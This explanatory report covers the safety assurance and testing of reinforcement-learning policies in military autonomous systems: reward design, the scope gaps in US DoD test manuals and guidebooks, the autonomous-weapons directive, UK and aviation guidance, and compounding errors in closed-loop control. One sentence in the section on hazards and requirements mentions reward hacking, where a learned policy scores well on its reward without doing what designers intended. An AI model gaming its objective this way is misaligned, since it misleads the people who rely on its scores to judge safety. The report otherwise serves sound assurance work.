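# Safety assurance and testing of reinforcement learning components in military autonomous systems

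## Reinforcement learning and safety assurance: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. The reward function is the formula that calculates each score. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Both subjects are relevant when someone has to decide whether a military vehicle, aircraft or weapon containing an RL-trained policy is fit to field.

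The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists five applications with clear military relevance: autonomous vehicle navigation, the design of robot motion controllers, automated defensive weapon systems, electronic warfare (the contest over radio and radar signals) and active power management. The consequences of a bad policy can range from a drained battery in power management to a defensive weapon firing on a friendly aircraft.

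### Learning from a reward

Supervised learning (SL), the more familiar kind of machine learning, trains on examples that each come with a known correct output, such as a photograph labeled "truck". RL has no such labels. According to the Department of Defense (DoD, since 2025 also called the Department of War), the correctness of an individual choice in RL can be determined only at the end of the task, from how well the agent met its goal. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, since many RL designs give a reward at every step. But the reward for a step does not show whether that step was a good choice, because a vehicle rewarded for moving closer to its destination may be driving into a dead end.

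The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A small case from Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, shows the parts. A wheeled vehicle carries goods across open ground to a goal, past eight unsafe zones that may damage the load and one obstacle that would wreck the vehicle. In the notation of Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the process has four parts:

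- *S*, the set of states. Here a state records where the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle are, and how much energy remains.
- *A*, the set of actions. Here an action is a pair of speed commands, one for each wheel, between −1 and 1.
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the transition probabilities: how likely state *s′* is to follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. On mud the same command will not always move the vehicle the same distance.
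- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward for that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance, and not on how the vehicle got there.

Imrie and colleagues reward each step in proportion to the distance it closes to the goal, deduct 0.1 for a step inside an unsafe zone and deduct 10 for a collision. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. This sum is the return:

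*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Its value *V*^π(*s*) is the expected return from starting in *s* and following π. *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in *s* and following π afterwards. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

The discount factor γ can change how much danger a vehicle accepts, even though it looks like a technical setting. In an invented example, the goal is four metres away, each metre gained earns 1, and each step in an unsafe zone loses 0.1. The straight route takes four steps and crosses the zone on the second and third, so its rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. A detour avoids the zone but takes six steps, gaining half a metre on each of the first four and a full metre on each of the last two. With γ at 0.99,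 the detour returns 3.88 and the straight route 3.74, so the better policy takes the detour. With γ at 0.9, the straight route returns 3.27 and the detour 2.97, so the better policy drives through the zone, although the danger is the same.

### What training leaves behind

Training runs in episodes. In Imrie and colleagues' plan, each episode places the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle at random and ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has used 500 timesteps. Two neural networks learn together. The critic uses the rewards so far to estimate how good an action is in a given state. The actor, which is the policy itself, shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Training takes place in a simulator, as it usually does for physical systems, because the agent needs a very large number of attempts and many of the early ones fail.

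For a tiny problem, the policy could be a table with one row per state. Ellis and colleagues point out that such exact methods require the agent to visit each state many times, which is impractical when there are as many states as positions a vehicle can occupy in a field. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, whose adjustable parameters let it act in states it never visited. This makes the method useful, but it is also a large part of why it is hard to assure, because the network will output some action for any input, whether or not training covered anything like it.

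Developers usually freeze the network after training, so its parameters no longer change and it goes into the vehicle as a fixed function. In the York example, it takes 48 range readings and returns two wheel speeds. None of the readings measures remaining energy, so the policy cannot take it into account, although the vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this use of a frozen network "offline learning". In "online learning", the system continues to learn from live inputs in real time. If a policy keeps learning after deployment, it may no longer be the policy that was tested, and only continued monitoring can show whether its safety features have survived.

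### Autonomy, components and systems

The DoD considers a machine autonomous when it carries out a delegated task without external control. AI is one way to achieve this, though people often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably. An autonomous system may use no machine learning, and a person may still make every decision in a system that uses it extensively.

The Department of Defense illustrates the point with a driverless ground vehicle. One component uses machine learning to interpret camera images. A second plans the route, perhaps with hand-coded rules. A third combines the two outputs and determines when to brake, steer and signal. An RL policy would fit most naturally as the third component. Testers can examine each component by itself, but they must examine it again once it is installed because some interactions occur only in the whole vehicle. Aircraft engineers likewise test flight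 controls first as a subsystem and then in the air.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that mission outcomes may be the best measure of an entire system, and that a learned component may need narrower measures, such as how well it copes with a changed environment or recovers from faults.

The boundary between component and system is less firm with RL. Engineers can measure an image classifier's error rate on stored photographs, without a vehicle. An RL policy works in a closed loop, in which its outputs change the inputs it receives next, so engineers can measure little about it without a vehicle or a simulation of one. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the safety requirements on the component and the system coincide where the policy has complete control of the vehicle, and overlap only partly where it controls just the steering.

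### Hazards, requirements and arguments

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The DoD refers its testers to MIL-STD-882E, a military standard on system safety, for the detailed practice. A safety requirement turns a hazard into a checkable limit.

For the goods vehicle, Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study, a structured exercise in which engineers examine how each part of a design might deviate from its intended behaviour. They found that around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones could put the load at substantial risk, and reasoned that a damaged vehicle endangers the people who must retrieve it. They therefore required the vehicle to reach the goal with energy left at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and hit the obstacle on no more than one mission in ten.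 These thresholds suit a demonstration but would be very loose for a real vehicle with people nearby.

The number 20 in the second requirement does not appear in the reward function, which deducts the same 0.1 for the first timestep in a zone as for the fiftieth. Training also maximises an average over many episodes, while the requirement applies to each mission. A policy can therefore earn a high return and still break the requirement. This can happen even without reward hacking, in which behaviour scores well on the reward function but is not what the designers wanted. A rising reward curve shows that the agent is learning something, but not that the vehicle is safe, so Imrie and colleagues advise developers to assume that the reward reveals very little about overall behaviour.

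Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it is right for its use. The DoD takes validation to mean meeting the sponsor's operational need in "the most realistic environment achievable". The goods vehicle could satisfy all three requirements and still fail validation if the real ground has moving trucks on it, because the requirements don't cover them.

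"Validation" also has other meanings in this literature. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) uses it to mean determining how accurately a simulation represents the real world for its intended uses. In machine learning, a validation dataset is the data that developers use to tune a model before its final test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the operational testing manual for AI-enabled systems, uses the term in this sense, though the manual does not apply to RL. A contractor who describes a controller as validated may therefore mean that it met the user's need in realistic conditions, which is validation of the system, or only that its settings are tuned or that the simulator is accurate.

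An assurance case organises such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. For the goods vehicle, the main claim might be that the policy is safe enough to carry this load over ground of a certain kind. The supporting claims would be that the requirements cover the hazards, that the simulator resembles the ground, and that the trials were numerous enough. The phrase "ground of a certain kind" states the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The argument does not apply outside those conditions.

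### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental test and evaluation takes place during design and development. In the US, it should begin while officials are still writing the requirements, so that each one can be confirmed by testing. It is meant to find faults and limits early enough for engineers to act on them, and to inform managers of the risks.

Operational test and evaluation is closer to a judgement on the result of development. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98*, testers have typical military users operate a system representative of the one troops will receive, under realistic combat conditions. They assess its operational effectiveness, which is how well a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, and its operational suitability, which is how well the unit can deploy and sustain it in the field. Safety is one of many items under suitability, along with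 reliability, maintainability, logistics and training. Because design changes cost less early on, the Department of Defense also wants operational testers to draw on developmental test events where they can, so the two kinds of testing overlap in time.

Live fire test and evaluation exposes a system in its combat configuration to the threats it is likely to meet. For offensive weapons, it also means firing them at realistic targets. The threats include cyberattack and electromagnetic attack as well as shells and fragments. Cyber and electromagnetic attacks may matter more than blast for an RL policy, because interference with the sensors changes the inputs the policy acts on while leaving the vehicle intact.

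### Why the military setting is harder

A company's delivery robots face many of the same hazards as an army's supply vehicles, but not normally an enemy. The DoD calls an environment contested when enemy activities detect, disrupt, deceive or destroy friendly capabilities. Such activities undermine the assumption in ordinary testing that nobody is choosing the conditions to make the system fail. The York vehicle, for example, trained with its obstacle placed at random, and a collision rate measured that way is a poor guide to performance where an opponent has chosen the spot. Freezing the policy helps the tester, but it also helps the opponent, because a weakness exploited once can probably be exploited again.

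Live data, meaning data from physical systems rather than simulations, are also scarce where they matter most. A car maker can record millions of kilometres on the roads its customers will use, but an army cannot record a future war, and peacetime exercises capture only some of what an enemy might do. Ellis and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. They think this problem is especially acute for government systems in contested environments. The safety argument for a military system therefore has to rely more on simulation than it would for a civil one.

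Missions also change. The Department of Defense expects that commanders may order new tactics at short notice as threats shift, and it wants software updates to keep pace. With hand-written code, engineers can often change a few lines and focus retesting on what those lines affect. A new task for an RL policy may require a new reward function and another training run, which can unintentionally alter other behaviour. The Department of Defense notes that learned models in general may differ after repeated training on the same inputs, so retraining may change a policy even when the task stays the same. Evidence about the old policy therefore applies to the new one only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike.

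## What official guidance covers and what it leaves out

A programme office must find out which rules apply to an RL-trained controller before it can decide how much evidence the controller needs. Each official document has a scope clause that sets out which systems or techniques it covers, and these clauses differ on RL. The US operational testing manual leaves RL out, a US guidebook on developmental testing covers it briefly, and the main British policy includes it by name.

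US defence documents also differ in how binding they are. A directive sets policy, an instruction turns policy into duties, and a manual gives procedures for carrying them out. None of these is a statute, but all bind the department's own organisations, including the armed services, and apply to contractors mainly through contracts. A guidebook only gives advice. CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, told testers in a briefing that instructions and manuals set out what they must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. If a manual omits a technique, testers therefore have no duty under it to use that technique, whereas an omission from a guidebook only leaves them without advice.

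### The operational testing manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 has the most explicit exclusion of reinforcement learning (RL). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees this kind of testing, issued the manual on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but under paragraph 1.1.b it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Paragraph 1.1.a(5) would otherwise cover an RL policy, because it includes systems that use machine learning, neural networks and other adaptive algorithms, "with a focus on supervised learning applications as the most mature area" for test procedures. The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types of AI "mature".

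The department's stated reason is that procedures for testing RL are not ready. It does not claim that RL is too dangerous to field or that nobody is fielding it. This position is candid, and probably better than applying rules for image classifiers to a technique they do not fit. But the manual sets no date for the update and no standard for judging when the procedures are mature. It gives the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer a general duty to issue testing methods for AI, without specifically mentioning RL.

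Paragraph 1.1.b doesn't make clear how much of a system it excludes from the manual. Suppose a driverless vehicle has a camera classifier trained by supervised learning and a steering controller trained by reinforcement learning. On a narrow reading, the paragraph excludes only the controller, and the manual still covers the classifier and the vehicle as a whole. On a broad reading, it excludes the entire vehicle because the vehicle contains the controller.

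The narrow reading fits the text better. Paragraph 1.1.a(2) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems however they were trained, and the glossary defines an autonomous system by its authority to make decisions without human intervention. Paragraph 1.1.b names techniques but not the systems that contain them. The narrow reading also has a problem, because the manual requires test planners to consider each model in a system and the combined outcome of all the models. They can hardly do that for a vehicle if they leave out its steering.

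The phrase "other advanced types of AI" is even vaguer, since the glossary doesn't define it or generative AI. The manual also calls for tools to evaluate "advanced AI models" and requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. These passages may be left over from a draft with a wider scope. A tester cannot tell from the wording alone whether the manual covers a technique unless it names that technique.

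Much of the manual would suit an RL policy well:

- Test plans must record when and how often developers train each model, and whether they train it during test events.
- If engineers compress a network to run on different hardware, testers must consider how that may change its behaviour.
- Test organisations must support monitoring in the field, including automated alerts and a return to earlier versions or safer modes.
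- The test strategy must include a way to assess safety in functions where AI is critical.

None of this requires examples with known correct answers, but the manual's rules on datasets and the performance metrics it names do. Accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions over a dataset. Precision is the share of a model's positive classifications that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. A steering policy does not classify anything, so testers cannot score it meaningfully on any of these metrics. The manual lets programmes derive further metrics for their own needs, and a programme that chose to apply the manual to RL would depend almost entirely on that provision.

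Access to the developer's work raises a similar problem. The manual directs test organisations to help shape contracts so that they can obtain datasets, model architectures, trained parameters and details of training methods, such as the choice of hyperparameters (the settings that control learning). This list does not mention the reward function. A reasonable tester would treat it as part of the training method, but a contractor who considered it proprietary might not, and without it nobody outside the company can see what the training was meant to encourage. A programme office with an RL component would do well to name the reward function in the contract.

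### What still applies to an excluded component

A system whose controller falls outside the manual must still undergo operational testing. The same office issued the manual's parent instruction, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), on the same day. Its stated purpose covers systems and services bought through the Defense Acquisition System, without limiting them by training technique. Troops would therefore still have to operate the RL-steered vehicle under realistic conditions before the department judged it effective and suitable.

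Four other manuals of the same date cover software testing, survivability and lethality testing, test planning, and the verification and validation of simulations. The simulation manual, 5000.102, matters particularly for RL because training and much of the testing take place in a simulator. RL components still fall under these manuals, but not under the additional guidance that the department wrote for AI.

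For systems on the department's test oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception to the manual or deviation from its procedures. A programme that wanted to skip a required step for its image classifier would therefore need the director's approval. The manual requires no steps for an RL component outside its scope, so the programme has no exception to request. The director still reviews the test documents of listed programmes under instruction 5000.98 and could object then, but would have to notice the RL component and know what to ask about it.

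The update had not appeared by 11 July 2026, nineteen months after the manual's issue. On that date, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed 5000.101 with its original date and no recorded change. The list was current, since it included a change to the Medal of Honor manual from the day before, as well as a new manual from February 2026, 5000.103, on developmental testing for cyber threats. The department had therefore neither replaced nor cancelled 5000.101, so the exclusion of RL still applied. The parent instruction was also unchanged on 5 September 2026, according to the department's list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*.

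### The developmental testing guidebooks

A different Pentagon office, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, is responsible for developmental testing, and it set a different scope for its guidance. Its guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), is dated 27 February 2025 in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, eleven weeks after the manual. The guidebook includes RL in its scope, defines it and offers brief metrics, but defers "a more complete discussion".

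This is enough to help a tester recognise an RL component, but not to design a test programme. Some of the guidebook's general advice is more helpful. The Department of Defense wants developmental tests to inform the people who plan how a unit will use the system as well as the engineers who build it. It highlights emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, and calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants. Both matter for RL because a policy may complete its task in a way no designer anticipated, and an operator who has watched it succeed fifty times may not expect an odd manoeuvre on the next run.

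Still, a programme could ignore all this without breaking any rule. The CSIAC slides show a place for a "Future 5000.DT", apparently a binding instruction on developmental testing to accompany the operational one. On 5 September 2026, the Department of War's list had no such instruction and still included the general test and evaluation instruction of November 2020, number 5000.89, unchanged. The most specific US text on testing RL was therefore advisory, and it applied to developmental testing, the earlier stage.

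The same office then published a guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025. The Department of Defense wrote it for systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement, regardless of how their software was developed. The guidebook applies equally to two self-driving supply vehicles on the same route, even if one follows hand-written rules and the other uses an RL policy.

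Defining the scope this way prevents a contractor from avoiding it by renaming the training method, and the department need not revise it when a new method arrives. Many of the hazards also come from what the vehicle does. A driverless truck can run someone over however its software was developed. The disadvantage is that testers receive advice about autonomy in general and have to work out separately what a reward function or an unrealistic simulator adds to the risk.

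Guidance scoped by autonomy can also leave out some RL components. For example, a policy trained by RL might recommend power settings to an engineer, who accepts or rejects each one. Because a person still makes every decision, the autonomous systems guidebook may not apply, even though the policy could have any of the faults that RL training produces. The tester would then need the guidebook for AI-enabled systems. Most military uses of RL also involve autonomy, and for those, using both guidebooks is sensible.

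### The directive on autonomous weapons

Weapons come under a document with more force, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It came from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, took effect on 25 January 2023 with the approval of the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and replaced a version from November 2012. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that are crewed or remotely operated. Like the autonomous systems guidebook, it defines its scope by what the system does, so an RL policy that controlled the firing of a defensive gun would fall under it just as a hand-written program would.

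The directive's exclusions depend on the type of equipment. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides remotely, or unarmed platforms. It also excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, which an official told DefenseScoop the 2012 version had excluded too. The directive would cover a defensive gun even if its software were simple, but it would not cover the goods vehicle of Imrie and colleagues because the vehicle is unarmed, even though it could kill someone in a collision.

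A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive also does not cover science and technology work, and that it bans no particular weapon. The research exclusion may matter more for RL than for other software, because researchers may settle the reward function and the simulator long before a weapon programme starts, and later engineers may keep both. Breaking Defense described the 2023 revision as a clarification without major new limits. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a new working group to oversee the process.

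The Department of Defense cites the directive as part of the operational testing manual's authority and requires operational test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies. An autonomous weapon with an RL-trained controller is therefore subject to the directive's testing rules, but the manual that should supply the detailed procedures leaves the controller out. The test team has to find its own method for testing it.

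The directive's reach depends heavily on its definitions, which other governments need not share. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The directive supplies its own for US purposes. A British or French official could therefore classify the same RL-controlled weapon differently from a US official without either being wrong.

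The January 2023 version of the directive is the latest confirmed, but it may soon change, if it has not already. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that to keep up with AI. On 13 August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 version with no changes. No press report of an update had come to light by early December, though the department could have issued a new version without attracting coverage.

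Public argument about the revision has mostly concerned its definitions. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that tighter wording would be enough. CSIS wants a larger change. It would treat the kill chain itself, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that sorts sensor data or proposes targets, even if it is not installed in any weapon, and would cover some RL planning software for the first time. Both proposals classify systems by what they do, so neither would by itself give testers a way to examine an RL policy.

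NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a 2026 defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would also have to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A statute would make it harder for the department to weaken rules it finds inconvenient, but the yearly review in the presidential memorandum makes it easier to update the rules as testing methods improve.

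### The United Kingdom

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) policy on dependable AI in defence from November 2024, lists RL in command-and-control and autonomous systems as in scope. The Pentagon's operational testers made the opposite choice about RL at almost the same time. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) contains the ministry's internal rules, and the first part of JSP 936 is a directive that MOD organisations must follow. Command and control is the work of directing forces, so the policy can apply to software that advises a commander as well as software that steers a vehicle.

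JSP 936 also allows teams to tailor its requirements to their project. This is sensible, since a controller that manages a battery needs less scrutiny than one that manages a weapon, but it means the project team makes part of the scope decision that would otherwise be set in published policy. Anyone can read in the US manual that RL is outside its scope, but if a British team reduces the requirements for an RL component, the decision will probably be recorded in project files that few outsiders see. The quality of that decision will depend on who has to approve it.

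Guidance can include RL in its scope without providing a method for assuring it. JSP 936 refers to Def Stan 00-055, the MOD standard for the safety of programmable elements (software and programmable electronics), which takes effect through contracts. The standard is relevant because a frozen policy runs as software, but code that executes a policy correctly can still drive a vehicle into a ditch if the policy was poorly trained. The team therefore also needs an argument about the training. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and SCSC-153B, guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, offer possible structures for that argument.

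### Civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators, who have more experience than almost anyone in approving safety-critical software, also began with the better-understood techniques. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabeled data). It leaves reinforcement learning for later work. The paper is non-binding guidance for companies seeking approval.

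The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been jointly writing a development standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their working group limited the first edition to supervised learning models that developers train before use and then freeze. Such a standard gains regulatory weight when an authority accepts it as a way to show that a product meets the rules.

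The line is close to the one in the US manual, but the approval system is different. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, so a manufacturer that wants to use an RL-trained flight controller has to agree a special route with the regulator or leave the controller out. The US Defense Department decides on the airworthiness of military aircraft itself, under its instruction 5030.61 of December 2024.

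The table gives the force and scope rule of each document and how it treats RL.

| Document | Force | Scope rule | Treatment of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101, Department of Defense, December 2024 | Binding within the department | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with a focus on SL | Excluded by name; no change listed by 11 July 2026 |
| Instruction 5000.98, Department of Defense, December 2024 | Binding within the department | Systems and services bought through the Defense Acquisition System | No exclusion in its stated purpose; no AI-specific procedures for RL |
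| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems, Department of Defense, February 2025 | Advice | Developmental testing of systems that use AI | Definition and brief metrics; fuller discussion deferred |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems, Department of Defense, September 2025 | Advice | Systems that remove or greatly reduce human involvement | Included where the system is autonomous |
| Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense, January 2023 | Binding within the department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems | Included where it controls such a function; update ordered in June 2026 |
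| JSP 936, MOD, November 2024 | Binding within the ministry | AI in defence, with tailoring | Included by name for command-and-control and autonomous systems |
| Def Stan 00-055, MOD | Binding through contracts | Safety of programmable elements | Relevant to the software that runs a policy |
| Concept paper, second issue, EASA, March 2024 | Guidance | SL and unsupervised learning | Left for later work |
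| ARP6983 / ED-324, SAE and EUROCAE, first edition | Industry standard | SL models trained before use and then frozen | Outside the first edition |

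## Judging correct behaviour without an answer key

Procedures for testing supervised learning (SL) are mature largely because testers have an answer key. People label a collection of examples, developers train a model on some of them, and testers compare the model's outputs on the rest with the labels. Suppose a tester holds back 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show trucks. The classifier identifies 90 photographs as trucks, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its accuracy is 97%, but a classifier that never identified any photograph as a truck would still score 90%. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives a more extreme example, in which a model that always predicts no terrorist attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

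These calculations require that someone knows the right answer for each photograph and that the classifier's answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Usually, neither condition holds for a steering policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL).

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is correct, such as the label on a photograph. Software engineers call it the oracle problem when they cannot specify the correct output exactly, as Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gimitest*, which presents a tool for testing RL policies.

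Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers can seldom define safe behaviour for a single pair of state and action, and should analyse the sequence of steps instead. If the goods vehicle is three metres from the obstacle and turns left, turning right might have been just as good, and whether left was wise depends on what the policy does over the next twenty steps. A few single actions are clearly unsafe, such as driving at full speed towards an obstacle ten centimetres ahead.

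In principle, a tester could use *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, as an answer key. The tester would mark each decision by how far the chosen action's *Q*\* falls below the best action's. But calculating *Q*\* amounts to solving the task, and a developer who could do that would not need to train a policy by trial and error. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from the Test* that the optimal solution is either unknown or too hard to compute in the complex environments where people use deep RL.

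### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's operational testing manual, 5000.101, organises the testing of supervised learning around four datasets: training, validation, test and independent test. The manual excludes reinforcement learning (RL), so no programme has to test an RL policy this way, but trying to do so shows what makes RL policies difficult to test.

Developers fit the model to the training dataset, and the manual forbids using that dataset to evaluate operational performance. An RL developer usually starts with no such dataset. The agent produces its own data by acting, and its policy at each stage of training influences which states it visits next. A vehicle that learns early to keep left will gather plenty of experience of the left side of the field and little of the right. A log of the whole training run would mix the behaviour of many successive policies, and only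 the last policy goes into the vehicle, so a tester could not review the log like a folder of photographs.

Imrie and colleagues replace the dataset with a training plan, which specifies details such as the simulator, how episodes run and end, and what the team will record. They assess the plan for four properties that reviewers look for in supervised learning data. Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real dynamics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Relevance means that simulated sensor inputs match those of the deployed vehicle, and balance means that training encourages exploration and revisits states where appropriate.

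Developers tune a model on a validation dataset drawn from the same population as the training data. The nearest RL counterpart is a batch of trial runs. Imrie and colleagues planned 1,000 runs, with objects placed at random, to choose between candidate policies. They allow the candidates to have different reward functions. When the functions differ, comparing rewards is meaningless, so the team has to count arrivals and collisions instead.

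Once training is complete, developers and testers share a test dataset so that they evaluate the model consistently. For RL, they could share a list of starting conditions. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state together with a key that fixes every random event in the simulator, so a deterministic policy will produce the same run each time. But two different policies will start in the same state and then diverge. If one crashes at step 200 and the other does not, the second may never have faced the situation in which the first crashed. Outside the simulator, testers cannot use a key to fix conditions such as mud or wind.

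The independent test dataset has the strictest rules. It must share no instances with the other three datasets, stay hidden from the developers, and represent operational conditions, including unfamiliar examples and possible erroneous inputs. For RL, the rule against shared instances achieves very little. A simulator that places objects at random on continuous ground almost never repeats an arrangement, so any new batch complies even if it tests only the kinds of conditions the policy trained in. Testers need to withhold whole kinds of conditions, such as a type of terrain, a sensor fault or an enemy tactic. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. An RL tester could do this by comparing the states visited in testing with those visited in training, if the developer logged them.

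The goods vehicle's verification team wrote a test plan that the developers could not see, with 500 random runs and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. On the random runs, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 timesteps in unsafe zones. When it started close to the obstacle, it reached the goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 timesteps in unsafe zones, which broke two of its three requirements. Random runs alone would probably have missed the problem, even if hidden from the developers.

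### How errors compound in a closed loop

Suppose a controller makes a wrong decision 0.1% of the time, and its errors are independent. At ten decisions a second, it makes 1,000 decisions in a 100-second mission. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such missions contain at least one error.

That may still be tolerable, because the average is only one error per mission and a single bad steering command may do no harm. But this reasoning assumes that errors are independent, and in a closed loop they usually aren't. A wrong turn changes where the vehicle is, and the policy may be much less reliable in the new position.

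Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They studied policies that learn to copy an expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary SL, with the expert's action in each state as the label. All the training examples come from states that the expert visited, so the clone has no examples to follow once it strays from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

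*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a mission, π is the clone and π\* the expert. *T* is the number of decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the clone's error rate over the states the expert visits. The square arises because a longer mission has both more chances for a first error and more later decisions which that error can affect. This is an upper limit, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the mission length.

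The table compares independent errors with an invented extreme case, in which the first error puts the vehicle in a state it cannot recover from and every later decision is also wrong. The error rate before the first error is 0.1% in both cases.

| Decisions in the mission | Missions with at least one error | Average wrong decisions if errors are independent | Average wrong decisions if there is no recovery |
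|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

Between 10 and 100 decisions, the last column rises 89-fold, close to the 100-fold increase expected if it grew with the square of the number of decisions. It then rises more slowly, because a mission of 1,000 decisions cannot contain more than 1,000 wrong ones. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) limits the number of extra wrong decisions to the smaller of *T* and *T*²ε (ignoring constant factors). At 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, both are 1,000, so the theorem no longer rules out any number of wrong decisions.

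On a long mission, one of these two controllers averages one wrong decision and the other averages 368. A tester who scored them on held-out recordings of the expert would measure an error rate of 0.1% for both and miss this difference, because the recordings contain none of the states that follow a controller's own mistakes.

Much depends on whether the vehicle can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *T* is the mission's length, ε is the policy's error rate over the states it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On open ground *u* may be small, and the extra cost then grows only in proportion to the mission's length. On a cliff road *u* could be large, because one wrong action could end the mission. Their training method, DAgger, lets the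 learner drive, records the states it reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each one, and adds the answers to the training data.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that even with plain cloning, the clone's shortfall can grow linearly with the length of the task rather than with its square, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed range. Their proof requires a suitable training objective and a family of policies that includes the expert's own. They also cloned experts for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the shortfall did not increase with the length of the task when the total reward was held to a fixed scale.

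Theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as wheel speeds. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that, in the worst case, the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. They argue that the more hopeful results rely on matching the expert's actions more closely than is possible when an action is a real number rather than a choice from a list. More varied demonstrations can avoid the problem, as can policies that commit to several actions at a time. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, but its error did not grow this way, so the worst case is evidently not typical.

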